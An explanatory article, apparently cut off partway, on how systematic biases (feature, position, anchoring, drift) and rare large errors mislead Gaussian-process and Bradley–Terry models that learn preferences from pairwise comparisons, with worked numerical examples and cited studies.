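# How biased pairwise comparisons mislead Gaussian-process preference learning

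## How does a Gaussian process learn from pairwise comparisons?

Gaussian-process preference learning is a statistical method for estimating how much a person values each of many options from pairwise comparisons, which are answers to questions of the form "Do you prefer A or B?". From a few dozen answers, it estimates the value of every option, including options the person has never seen, and measures how uncertain each estimate is. Engineers and designers use it where quality is easy to recognise but hard to put into numbers. An algorithm often uses the model to choose the next pair to show and finally to recommend one option.

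The method accounts only for random mistakes, which cancel out over many answers. People also make mistakes that do not cancel out, such as always favouring the brighter of two images regardless of what else they contain. A model that does not account for these mistakes can assign high confidence to the wrong preferences, and a search that relies on it can stop at an option that is good but not the best. To see why, we need to work through the arithmetic of how one answer changes the estimates.

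### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting specimens does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The proportion of trials in which specimen A beats specimen B therefore indicates how far apart their typical impressions are.

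The simplest version of Thurstone's law assumes that all impressions fluctuate independently and with the same standard deviation. The distance between A and B, in units of that standard deviation, is then √2 times the normal deviate of the proportion of comparisons that A wins. If A wins 76 comparisons out of 100, the deviate is 0.71 and the distance is 1. The calculation uses no physical measurement. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit "frankly subjective" but added that the law can still be checked for internal consistency: the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should match the distance from A to C.

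Asking for a score out of ten would be quicker, but people are often said to compare better than they score. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2021) treats this as well known and does not test it. A robotics study, *How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025), offers some indirect support. An expert watched a robot arm push a block towards a target and chose the better of two pushes. The expert had also written a cost formula that combined the duration of a push, its final distance from the target and the abruptness of its motion. The formula did not match the expert's choices. Even after the researchers changed the weights to fit those choices better, the expert preferred the push with the worse cost in several pairs. This supports the general claim only loosely, because it is one task and writing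 a formula is harder than giving a score. It does show that a skilled person can recognise a good outcome without being able to say what makes it good.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that each answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information. So a method that learns from comparisons has to use each answer to learn about as many options as it can.

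### The model

Suppose that each option x has a true utility f(x) for the person, which nobody observes directly. The prior describes what f might look like before the person answers any comparisons. Here it is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Setting its mean to zero everywhere leaves only the kernel to choose, a function k(x, y) that determines how strongly the utilities of x and y are correlated.

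*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) gives the example of a kernel that equals 1 when two options are identical and falls towards 0 as the squared distance between their features grows. Under this prior, two chairs that differ by a centimetre in height have almost the same utility, while the utilities of a chair and a hammock are nearly independent. The kernel lets an answer about one pair change the estimate for an option outside that pair.

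The other ingredient is the likelihood, which links utilities to answers. Chu and Ghahramani assume that at the moment of judgement an independent Gaussian disturbance with variance σ² enters the utility of each option, and that the person picks the option with the larger total. The difference between two such disturbances has variance 2σ². Writing s for its standard deviation, √2σ, gives the probit likelihood:

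P(x beats y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y))/s)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is the comparison noise. This is Thurstone's simplest case, with a Gaussian process added that correlates the options' utilities. When two options have equal utility, each is equally likely to win. The better option wins 84 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by s, and 98 per cent when they differ by 2s.

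The formula depends only on the difference f(x) − f(y), so the answers determine utility only up to an added constant. Bıyık and colleagues fix this constant by setting the utility of an arbitrary reference option to zero. The answers don't determine the scale of utility either, since doubling both f and s leaves every probability unchanged. Benavoli and colleagues choose σ so that s equals 1, which means measuring utility in units of the person's inconsistency.

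Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients. Let D stand for m answers, in the k-th of which option vₖ beat option uₖ, and let K be the matrix of kernel values for the options that have appeared. The posterior, the distribution over utilities after the answers, is

p(f | D) = (1/Z) · N(f; 0, K) · ∏ₖ Φ((f(vₖ) − f(uₖ))/s)

where N(f; 0, K) is the Gaussian prior and Z makes the total probability equal 1.

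If the person gave numerical scores with Gaussian error, the posterior would also be Gaussian and could be computed with a line of matrix algebra. A comparison instead multiplies the Gaussian by a factor of Φ, and the result is not Gaussian. After "A beats B", this factor makes large gaps in B's favour very improbable but barely reduces the weight on large gaps in A's favour, so the distribution leans to one side. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which belongs to a known family of asymmetric distributions. But its normalising constant is a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per answer, which takes a lot of computation.

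Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian in place of the posterior. It begins with a search for the single most probable set of utilities, the one that minimises

S(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ((f(vₖ) − f(uₖ))/s) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

The sum penalises utilities under which the observed answers would be unlikely. The quadratic term penalises utilities that the kernel makes unlikely, such as very different values for near-identical options. Chu and Ghahramani prove that the problem is convex, so a Newton search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. The minimiser becomes the mean of the approximating Gaussian. Its covariance is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ holds the second derivatives of the sum at the minimiser. The variance is small where the answers make S curve sharply.

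The kernel then extends the utility estimates to options that have never appeared in a pair. For any two options x and y with posterior means μ(x) and μ(y), the predicted probability that x wins is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(s² + v)), where v is the posterior variance of f(x) − f(y). Greater uncertainty about the utilities therefore moves the prediction closer to one half. Chu and Ghahramani set the kernel's width and the noise s to the values that make the observed answers most probable overall.

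Researchers disagree about how serious the Laplace approximation's errors are. Benavoli and colleagues call it very poor in most cases, because a symmetric Gaussian cannot match a skewed posterior. In their experiments, searches that used the exact posterior consistently found good options faster. Bıyık and colleagues accept the approximation for its speed. This disagreement doesn't address biased answers, because even an exact posterior is exact only for the likelihood used to compute it.

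### One answer, worked through

Suppose the utilities of two options, A and B, each have prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Let s = 1. The utility of a third option C, which the person has not seen, has correlation 0.8 with A's utility and 0.3 with B's. The person says that A beats B.

For a single answer the posterior mean and covariance do have a short formula, which Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, applies again after every comparison. The mean utility of any option x moves by

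(k(x, A) − k(x, B))/r · φ(η/r)/Φ(η/r)

where φ is the standard normal density, η is the prior mean of f(A) − f(B), and r² is the prior variance of that gap plus s².

The gap has prior variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Adding s² = 1 gives r² = 2. Since η is 0, the ratio φ/Φ is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798, and dividing by r = 1.414 gives 0.564. Each option moves by 0.564 times the difference between its covariance with A and its covariance with B.

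| Option | Covariance with A | Covariance with B | Difference | Mean after "A beats B" | Mean after "B beats A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.28 |

The expected gap between A and B rises from 0 to about 0.56. Option C gains as much as A does although the person has said nothing about it, because C resembles A more than it resembles B, and by the same margin. (The Laplace approximation would put the gap at 0.51, since it reports the peak of the skewed posterior and not its mean.)

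One answer reduces the variance of the gap only from 1 to 0.68. Under the model, the probability that A is truly better than B is now 3/4, and the probability that A would win if the person compared the same pair again is 2/3.

If the person meant A and said B, the last column of the table applies. The estimates move as far as they would have after the correct answer, but in the wrong direction, and C falls along with A. The shifts are the same size because the prior estimates for A and B were equal. Once the estimates lean towards A, an unexpected answer changes them more than an expected one. A second "A beats B" widens the gap by a further 0.29, whereas a "B beats A" shrinks it by 0.58, to about zero. Later answers that contradict an occasional mistake therefore pull the estimates back, provided that later answers are right more often than wrong.

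### From a model to a search

Bayesian optimisation is a way of finding the best input to a function that is costly to evaluate, with a probabilistic model deciding where to look next. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, gave the name preferential Bayesian optimisation to the version in which the only feedback is which of two options wins. They model the outcome of each pair directly and use a logistic curve where Chu and Ghahramani use a probit, but the loop is the same:

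1. Show the person a few pairs, often random ones, and fit the model to the answers.
2. Score possible next pairs with an acquisition function, a rule for how useful it would be to ask about each, and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Ask the person which of the two is better.
4. Refit the model with the new answer and go back to step 2 until the budget of questions runs out.
5. Recommend the option with the highest estimated utility.

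González and colleagues change the last step by recommending the option with the highest average chance of beating a rival. In either case, simple regret measures the outcome as the true utility of the best option minus that of the recommended option.

Step 2 has to balance two aims. Asking only about options that already look good can miss better ones elsewhere, and asking only about unfamiliar options wastes questions on bad ones. One acquisition function, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), scores a pair by the posterior expectation of the larger of its two utilities, E max(f(x), f(y)). De Witte and colleagues credit it to Lin and colleagues (2022). When the posterior is Gaussian the score works out as

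μ(x)Φ(d/τ) + μ(y)Φ(−d/τ) + τφ(d/τ)

with d = μ(x) − μ(y) and τ the standard deviation of f(x) − f(y). High means raise the score, and so does uncertainty about which of the two is better.

In the example above, after "A beats B", the pair A and B scores 0.40, B and C score 0.47, and A and C score 0.53, so EUBO would select A and C for the next comparison. Both look good, and the first answer didn't separate them because it raised their estimated utilities by the same amount. B is left out of the next comparison after a single loss.

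Thompson sampling instead draws one complete utility function at random from the posterior and picks the option with the highest utility under that function. It often picks options that are probably good and occasionally picks ones that are merely uncertain. In the example, A would rank above B in about three draws out of four. A comparison needs two options, and the methods differ in how they choose the pair. González and colleagues draw a random function over pairs and choose one member by its average chance of winning under that draw. In the version that De Witte and colleagues describe, the best option so far is compared with an option chosen by the random draw.

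De Witte and colleagues ran the loop on the block-pushing robot, whose controller has four adjustable time constants. Each run had two random comparisons and 13 that the algorithm chose, for 30 pushes in all. A push took about 20 seconds before tuning and about 6 with the best settings they found. EUBO did better than the two other acquisition functions they tried on the real robot, but they measured performance with the adjusted cost formula, which did not fully match the expert's judgments.

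Bıyık and colleagues had people teach a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf by comparing pairs of shots. In other applications that Ryzhov lists, users of exoskeletons or hearing aids try two configurations and report which works better, and a graphics artist steers a simulated smoke effect towards the look they want.

### Noise, bias and what the model assumes about the person

The probit likelihood assumes that a person answers every question using the same utility function. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on one pair doesn't help predict a mistake on the next. Finally, it assumes that the noise in each option's utility has a mean of zero, so no option looks better or worse than it is on average.

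Thurstone already had concerns about some of these assumptions. A judge in a generous mood rates both handwriting specimens too highly, but this does little harm because the excess cancels in the difference. Contrast is more troublesome because one unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse and so exaggerate the difference between them. When he extended the law from one judge to a group, he required that the group not be "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. De Witte and colleagues questioned whether their expert's utility was fixed. They suspected that the expert gave weight to different qualities early and late in a session, but found no repeatable pattern.

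The assumption of no systematic shift matters most, because violating it causes errors that more data cannot fix. Noise is the part of a person's error that changes from one answer to the next and averages out. Bias, written b, is a shift in the person's judgment of an option that stays the same however often they are asked. The answers then reveal an apparent utility g, and when each option has its own fixed bias, g = f + b.

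Suppose that A is truly better than B by 0.5 and that s = 1. With noise alone, A wins 69 per cent of the time. Nearly one answer in three is wrong, but over many repetitions the model still recovers the true gap, because a 69 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.5. Now suppose that B has attractive packaging, which adds 0.8 to its apparent utility every time. The apparent gap becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and A wins only 38 per cent of the time. With more repetitions, the model estimates a gap of −0.3 with less and less uncertainty. The answers about this pair are exactly those of a person who truly prefers B. A bias that raised A and B equally would have cancelled, so the damage comes from differences in bias between options.

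Misspecification is any mismatch between how answers arise and how a model assumes they arise. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, model three departures from consistent choice: options too close to tell apart, random error, and several conflicting utilities. They mention anchoring, framing and loss aversion, which behavioural economists have documented at length, but leave readers to model them. Ryzhov's proof that expected simple regret shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate does not cover such biases either, because it assumes that the noise in each comparison has mean zero.

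## What does the model learn when comparisons are systematically biased?

The biases that can mislead a model of comparisons are those that favour one option of the pair. A crowd worker's general generosity or harshness, for example, does not affect algorithms that use direct comparisons, as *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring* (2015) points out. If β stands for the net push towards x in a particular question, the answer follows

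P(x beats y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y) + β)/s)

The standard model assumes that β is always zero. Four kinds of bias break this assumption, and they differ in what β depends on.

| Bias | Net push β towards x when the alternative is y |
|---|---|
| Feature bias | b(x) − b(y), the same every time |
| Position bias | +c when x is on the left, −c when x is on the right |
| Context effects, including anchoring | varies with what the person saw earlier or sees alongside x |
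| Drift | the gap between x and y under the person's aim at that moment, minus the gap under their final aim |

The harm a bias does depends largely on whether a utility function other than the true one would produce the same answers. If one would, the model can fit that function perfectly, and the answers contain no sign of the bias.

### Feature bias

Suppose each option has a fixed bias b(x), so that β = b(x) − b(y). Adding β to the true gap gives g(x) − g(y), where g = f + b is the apparent utility. The answers then have exactly the form the model assumes, with g in place of f. The bias can take any shape. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a problem in which an evaluator may favour or disfavour whole groups of items, which amounts to a b that is constant within each group.

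More answers make matters worse. In the packaging example from the previous section, A's true lead of 0.5 appears as a gap of −0.3. If the gap has prior variance 1 and A wins exactly its expected 38 per cent of the comparisons, the Laplace approximation gives roughly these estimates:

| Comparisons of A with B | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
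| 10 | −0.26 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 100 | −0.30 | 0.13 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −0.30 | 0.04 | less than one in a trillion |

After ten comparisons, the model still assigns the correct order a probability of one in four, but after a thousand that probability is almost zero. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about g, not the distance between g and f.

A Gaussian process also extends the bias to options the person has never seen. If the kernel uses packaging as a feature, each win for B raises the estimates for other options with the same packaging.

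Even a better model could not learn f and b separately from these comparisons alone. Replacing f with f + h and b with b − h, for any function h of the options, leaves their sum g unchanged, along with the probability of every possible answer to every possible pair. In the example, the answers fit "A is better by 0.5 and the packaging adds 0.8 to B" exactly as well as "B is better by 0.3 and the packaging adds nothing". A suitable h can reverse how f ranks any two options. Statisticians call f and b non-identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine them.

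Knowing which feature causes the bias does not help either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the Bradley–Terry model, a widely used model of pairwise comparisons. The model gives each item a score and replaces Φ with the logistic curve L(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so that x beats y with probability L(score of x − score of y). The paper splits the score into a quality θ(x) and a bias a·z(x), where z is 1 for an elaborately worded text and 0 for a terse one. Raising every θ(x) by δ·z(x) and lowering a by δ leaves every win probability unchanged, for any δ.

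They checked the result on verdicts from language models acting as judges. They fixed a at various values, re-estimated all the qualities each time, and recorded how well the model could fit the verdicts. Across 48 sets of items, the best achievable log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places for every value of a. This held for sets with 240 comparisons and for sets with 6,320.

In a separate test, each set contained 30 answers of known quality, five of them fully correct. When Llama-3.1-8B was the judge, a model that ignored the bias placed only half of the correct answers in its top five on average, and adding comparisons did not raise that share. Xu and colleagues describe the impossibility as familiar in psychometrics but overlooked by people who try to correct language models' verdicts.

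A program will still return separate estimates of f and b if someone asks for them, but the prior determines the split. Suppose that f and b have independent Gaussian-process priors with kernel matrices K_f and K_b. Even if the comparisons revealed g exactly, the estimate of f would be

K_f (K_f + K_b)⁻¹ g

If K_b is ρ times K_f, this equals g/(1 + ρ), so the correction doesn't change how the options rank. If K_b allows only for an effect of brightness, the formula attributes part of the apparent value of brightness to bias, which is right only if the person doesn't really care about brightness.

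Switching from comparisons to scores doesn't solve the problem. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) considers notes that differ in quality and ideological leaning, rated by reviewers with leanings of their own. For any two notes with different leanings, a different set of qualities and leanings would produce exactly the same ratings but reverse which of the two is better. The paper concludes that ratings can't determine quality without outside knowledge of which reviewer ideology is neutral. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) studies course ratings that depend on the grades students received. It makes the problem solvable by assuming, among other things, that the expected biases sum to zero and that some biases are known to be no larger than others.

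Non-identifiability also makes feature bias hard to demonstrate in people, because an experimenter needs an independent standard of which option is better, and there is usually none for a person's taste. Xu and colleagues had such a standard for their language-model judges, and found that GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reanalyses a survey that asked 303 students in Vienna to choose between pairs of six European universities for a semester abroad. Knowing Italian added 1.00 to the fitted utility of Milan, which plausibly reflects a real benefit. A location in France, Italy or Spain subtracted 0.84. That coefficient would be the same whether the students were prejudiced against those countries or correctly expected to get less out of a semester there.

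### Position bias

Suppose that the option on the left gains c in apparent utility. If the interface chooses the sides at random, x gets this bonus half the time and y gets it the other half. Writing Δ for f(x) − f(y), the overall win rate of x is

½[Φ((Δ + c)/s) + Φ((Δ − c)/s)]

At Δ = 0 the two terms sum to 1, so x wins half the time. The expression rises with Δ, so the better option still wins more often than not, which preserves their order. But the bias moves the win rate closer to one half, so a model that ignores position estimates a smaller gap. The table shows the effect when c = s.

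| True gap Δ, in units of s | Win rate without bias | Win rate with bias | Gap that the model infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 2.28 |

For small gaps, the model infers the true gap multiplied by exp(−c²/2s²), which is 0.61 when c = s. If every gap shrank by the same factor, position bias would be indistinguishable from extra noise, because the answers determine utilities only relative to s. With c = s, the person would then have to answer about 2.7 times as many questions about a close pair for the model to reach the same certainty about its order.

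The table shows, however, that large gaps shrink proportionally less. If A leads B by s and B leads C by s, the inferred gaps are both 0.64, but the inferred gap between A and C is 1.41, more than their sum of 1.28. These answers narrowly fail Thurstone's consistency check, and no single utility function reproduces them exactly.

Randomising which option appears on the left is essential, because if x always appears there, β is always +c and position bias becomes feature bias. Even a partial imbalance can reverse the order. Suppose x is worse than y by 0.2s, c = s, and x appears on the left in 70 per cent of their comparisons. Then x wins 59 per cent of them. An interface that always put the current best option on the left would create such an imbalance.

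Unlike feature bias, position bias can be estimated from the comparisons themselves, because the same pair can appear both ways round. Statisticians have done this since at least 1977, when Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* presents it, an item of strength π_x that comes first beats one of strength π_y with probability

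γπ_x/(γπ_x + π_y)

When γ = 2, the first of two equally strong items wins two times out of three. If the scores are the logarithms of the strengths, the formula becomes the logistic curve with ln γ added to the difference in scores, so ln γ corresponds to c.

The formula assumes that the order effect is the same for every pair. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) considers the order effect's independence from the items' strengths an advantage, but *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) considers this constancy an important limitation. A more flexible version estimates an order effect for each item. This in effect treats "x on the left" and "x on the right" as two competitors, which doubles the number of strengths to estimate.

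Position bias doesn't always show up in people. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, had 193 online workers compare policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software chose the sides at random. The final question compared two methods' recommendations, and the side on which a recommendation appeared didn't significantly affect its win rate (p = 0.14). But the groups contained only 117 and 76 people, so a difference in win rates would have had to be roughly 14 percentage points to reach significance. The study could therefore have missed a c of up to about 0.18s. With random sides, a bias of that size would shrink the inferred gaps by less than 2 per cent.

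### Anchoring and other context effects

The third kind of bias is context-dependent: *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes human judgments as departing from the assumed model in systematic ways that vary with the situation. One example is anchoring, which *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) defines as relying heavily on a reference point, usually the first piece of information.

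Whether anchoring does harm depends on how it works. Suppose the first option sets a level m, and the person then judges each option at (1 − w)f(x) + wm, part of the way from its true utility to that level. The wm cancels when two options are compared, so with w = 0.3 every gap in utility shrinks by 30 per cent. The options keep their order, but the model overestimates the noise in the person's judgements.

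The result is different if the first option also shapes what the person looks for. Someone who sees a walnut desk first may judge later desks partly by how much they resemble it. Let the bias be w times the resemblance, measured from 0 to 1, with w = 1 and s = 1. If A is truly better than B by 0.5, but A's resemblance is 0.2 and B's is 0.9, the apparent gap is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and A wins only 42 per cent of the time. While the anchor stays the same, this is feature bias, with g = f + b, and the comparisons cannot separate f from b. More questions in the same session would not help, because a session has only one first option. Several sessions with different random starting points would average out some of the bias.

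A cue can matter in one comparison and not in another. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, imagine that the description of C mentions something relevant when the alternative is A but not when it is B. The person changes criterion between questions and may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent such a cycle. Cattelan explains that the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models rule it out by construction. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, these models predict that A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

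To allow for cycles, Chau and colleagues replaced f(x) − f(y) with a general function of the pair whose only constraint is that it changes sign when x and y swap places. Their model outperformed Chu and Ghahramani's on all the real-world datasets they tried, which they take as evidence that inconsistent preferences are widespread. We can't tell from the improvement why the choices were inconsistent, since changing criteria and changing aims can both produce cycles. Allowing cycles also makes it harder to search for the best option, because every option in a cycle loses to another.

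Direct evidence of carry-over from one question to the next is harder to find. Johnston and colleagues asked each participant two blocks of ten questions, one chosen by their algorithm and the other at random. They put three arithmetic puzzles between the blocks to reduce the influence of the first on the second. The order of the blocks made no detectable difference to the results (p = 0.43). Because every participant did the puzzles, we can't tell from this study whether the first block would have influenced the second without them.

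### Drift

People may also change their minds about what they want. Someone choosing a chair may care about looks at first and about comfort after trying a few. The model makes its recommendation at the end of the session, so the recommendation should match the person's utility at that point. Earlier answers reflect a different utility, but the standard model doesn't account for when each answer was given and weights them all equally.

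Suppose that x leads y by Δ₁ before the change of aim and by Δ₂ after it, and that a share λ of their comparisons took place before it. The overall win rate of x is

λΦ(Δ₁/s) + (1 − λ)Φ(Δ₂/s)

Let A lead by s on looks and B lead by s on comfort. If the person changes aim halfway through, A wins half the comparisons overall, and the model becomes increasingly certain that the two chairs are equally good. If 70 per cent of the comparisons came before the change, A wins 64 per cent of them and the model infers a lead of 0.35s for A, although the person now clearly prefers B. The estimate favours B only once the later comparisons of this pair outnumber the earlier ones. A search that has moved on to other pairs may never ask those questions. (The same formula describes two groups of people with different tastes, which the next section takes up.)

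In sport, where players' strength clearly changes, statisticians give old results less weight. Cattelan mentions a Bradley–Terry model of tennis that does this to predict future matches. Evidence of drift within a single session of preference questions is weak, and consists of little more than De Witte and colleagues' unconfirmed suspicion about their robotics expert.

### The closest model when no utility function fits

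Cycles, drift and randomised position bias can all produce answers that no utility function reproduces, but the fitting procedure still returns a utility function. For the Bradley–Terry model, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it returns the one whose predictions are closest to the true answer probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

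This divergence measures how much a wrong set of probabilities costs in predictive accuracy. If x really wins with probability p and the model predicts q, it equals

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.74 and q = 0.84, it is 0.032 nats per answer. After 100 answers, a model that predicts 0.84 will typically have assigned the data about 1/25 of the probability assigned by a model that predicts 0.74.

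Fitting by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of −ln(predicted probability of the answer given). Pukdee and colleagues showed that this average splits into two parts. One is a constant that comes from the person's own unpredictability. The other is proportional to the average divergence between true and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Only the second part depends on the scores, so fitting the model means minimising the weighted divergence. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) derive the same equivalence in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* and call this kind of misspecification "annotator misspecification".

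The weights, meaning how often each pair is compared, can greatly change the fitted model even when the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose those preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the person compares all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives the options equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If A–B and B–C instead come up four times as often as C–A, the closest model ranks A above B above C and predicts that A beats C 69 per cent of the time, although A wins only 30 per cent of those comparisons.

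The Vienna survey contains a milder compromise. When students compared the two directly, 144 preferred St. Gallen and 134 preferred Barcelona. Thurstone's model, fitted to all 15 pairs, puts Barcelona ahead, at 0.333 against 0.325. The difference is far too small to be meaningful, but the reversal shows how results from other pairs can outweigh a direct comparison.

When the answers fit a Bradley–Terry model, the divergence can reach zero, and the fit then recovers the true answer probabilities for every pair in the data. With feature bias, g generates these probabilities, so the utilities are wrong even though the fit is perfect. Checking how well the model predicts further answers from the same person would therefore not expose the problem, whereas cycles and drift leave a misfit that someone could look for.

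### Do comparisons keep their advantage over ratings?

A common argument for comparisons is that they are less biased than scores. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the theoretical case for comparisons depends on assuming this.

They begin with a common model in which each rating is the true reward plus a fixed bias plus noise. Such a bias can lift a worse option above the best one, and then no amount of data can identify the best. They consider this unrealistic because they think a biased person should still recognise the best option on average, so they assume that bias distorts rewards without changing their order. In their main example, an option with true reward r between 0 and 1 receives an average rating of r². This makes good options look further apart than they are and poor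 ones look closer together. For example, rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 become 0.64 and 1.0, while 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.04 and 0.16.

If only the ratings have this bias, comparisons work better. In the worst case, the loss from using n ratings shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4), while the loss from using n unbiased comparisons shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/2). At these rates, cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many ratings but only about 100 times as many comparisons.

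Ji and colleagues then gave the comparisons the same bias. In their "biased BTL" model (the letters stand for Bradley, Terry and Luce), the person compares the distorted rewards:

P(x beats y) = L(h(r(x)) − h(r(y)))

Here h is the distortion, such as h(r) = r². For a choice between two options whose distorted rewards lie between 0 and 1, they proved that the number of ratings needed to find the better option is always less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons needed, where σ² describes the variance of the rating noise. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is 4 or less. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2, twice the whole range of rewards, so comparisons can need fewer samples only when the ratings are extremely noisy.

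Because the distorted rewards in the theorem differ by at most 1, the better option can win at most L(1) = 73 per cent of the comparisons. The theorem therefore doesn't cover people who compare more reliably than that, and comparisons might still be the better choice for them. Ji and colleagues also argue that people are probably less biased when they compare than when they rate, since comparisons work well in practice. The inference is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's bias.

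The assumption that bias preserves order excludes the most damaging cases. If people always distort rewards by the same increasing function, the best option under g is also the best under f, and enough comparisons will find it. In the packaging example, which violates this assumption, both ratings and comparisons lead to the wrong option, so it no longer matters which needs fewer samples.

### From Bradley–Terry models to the probit Gaussian process

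Much of this theory concerns Bradley–Terry models, which use a logistic curve and give each item a separate score, whereas the Gaussian process uses the probit curve Φ and links the options through a kernel. The change of curve matters little because, after rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01.

In the Gaussian-process model, f and b still cannot be identified separately, because the probability of an answer depends on them only through their sum. This holds for any curve and any kernel. A model that ignores bias still learns quality plus bias. Xu and colleagues stated this result for Thurstone's model, the source of the probit likelihood, so it applies directly, but the Gaussian process also needs a kernel flexible enough to represent g and enough comparisons to determine g. An order effect like Davidson and Beaver's can be included by adding c inside Φ when x is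 on the left and subtracting it when x is on the right.

The Kullback–Leibler result carries over with two qualifications. Its proof relies on maximum-likelihood fitting, not on the shape of the curve, so Φ can replace L. First, the Gaussian process also has a prior, which pulls the estimates towards utilities that the kernel makes plausible. With a fixed set of options and a fixed kernel, the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate, but a typical session has only a few dozen answers, so the model learns a compromise between the closest fit and the prior. Second, Pukdee and colleagues assume that comparisons are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas preferential Bayesian optimisation chooses each pair based on earlier answers. The weights in the average divergence then depend on those answers, and therefore on the bias.

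The biased BTL theorem does not directly apply to a Gaussian process that learns about many options from each answer. Its constant, 0.25, comes from a logistic model of two options with no kernel, and Ji and colleagues did not prove a counterpart for the Gaussian process.

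## What does a long-tailed preference distribution do to the model?

The biases considered so far replace f with g = f + b, and they can do harm even when each one is small. In a long-tailed preference distribution, the harm comes from a few extreme values, which can be of at least three kinds. They can be rare errors in which a person picks a much worse option, the utilities of a few outstanding options, or the strong preferences of a minority in a group whose answers the model pools. Asking more questions often helps in the first two cases but doesn't resolve the third.

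### Rare but large errors

Under the probit model, mistakes are possible, but nearly all of them occur between options of similar utility. An option that is worse by 3s has only a 1 in 741 chance of winning a comparison.

Some human errors fit this pattern. Ou, Mayer and Butz note in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* that outside causes can make a choice differ from the underlying preference. A distracted person can press the wrong button at any gap, including 3s or 6s. Ou et al. also note that someone who cannot tell two options apart, or does not care, may choose at random, but this produces errors only where the gap is small.

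The table shows the penalty in the fit, −ln(probability of the answer given), for one answer that contradicts a gap of a given size. The middle column of penalties assumes that the person picks at random on 5 per cent of questions, which makes the probability of an answer 0.95Φ + 0.025.

| Gap that the answer contradicts | Probit | Probit with 5% random answers | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
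| 2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

The probit penalty grows roughly with the square of the gap, and the logistic penalty grows in proportion to the gap. If the model assumes that 5 per cent of answers are random, the penalty never exceeds 3.7, because even the least likely answer has a probability of at least 0.025.

The logistic column understates that curve's penalties because it measures the gap in the curve's own units. Rescaling the curve to match Φ as closely as possible multiplies the gap by 1.7, which raises the penalty at 3s to 5.1. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that choosing between the two curves amounts to choosing between Gaussian noise and Gumbel noise, which has a somewhat longer tail. Their tutorial also includes a model for perfectly consistent people, in which any contradiction has probability zero and the penalty is infinite.

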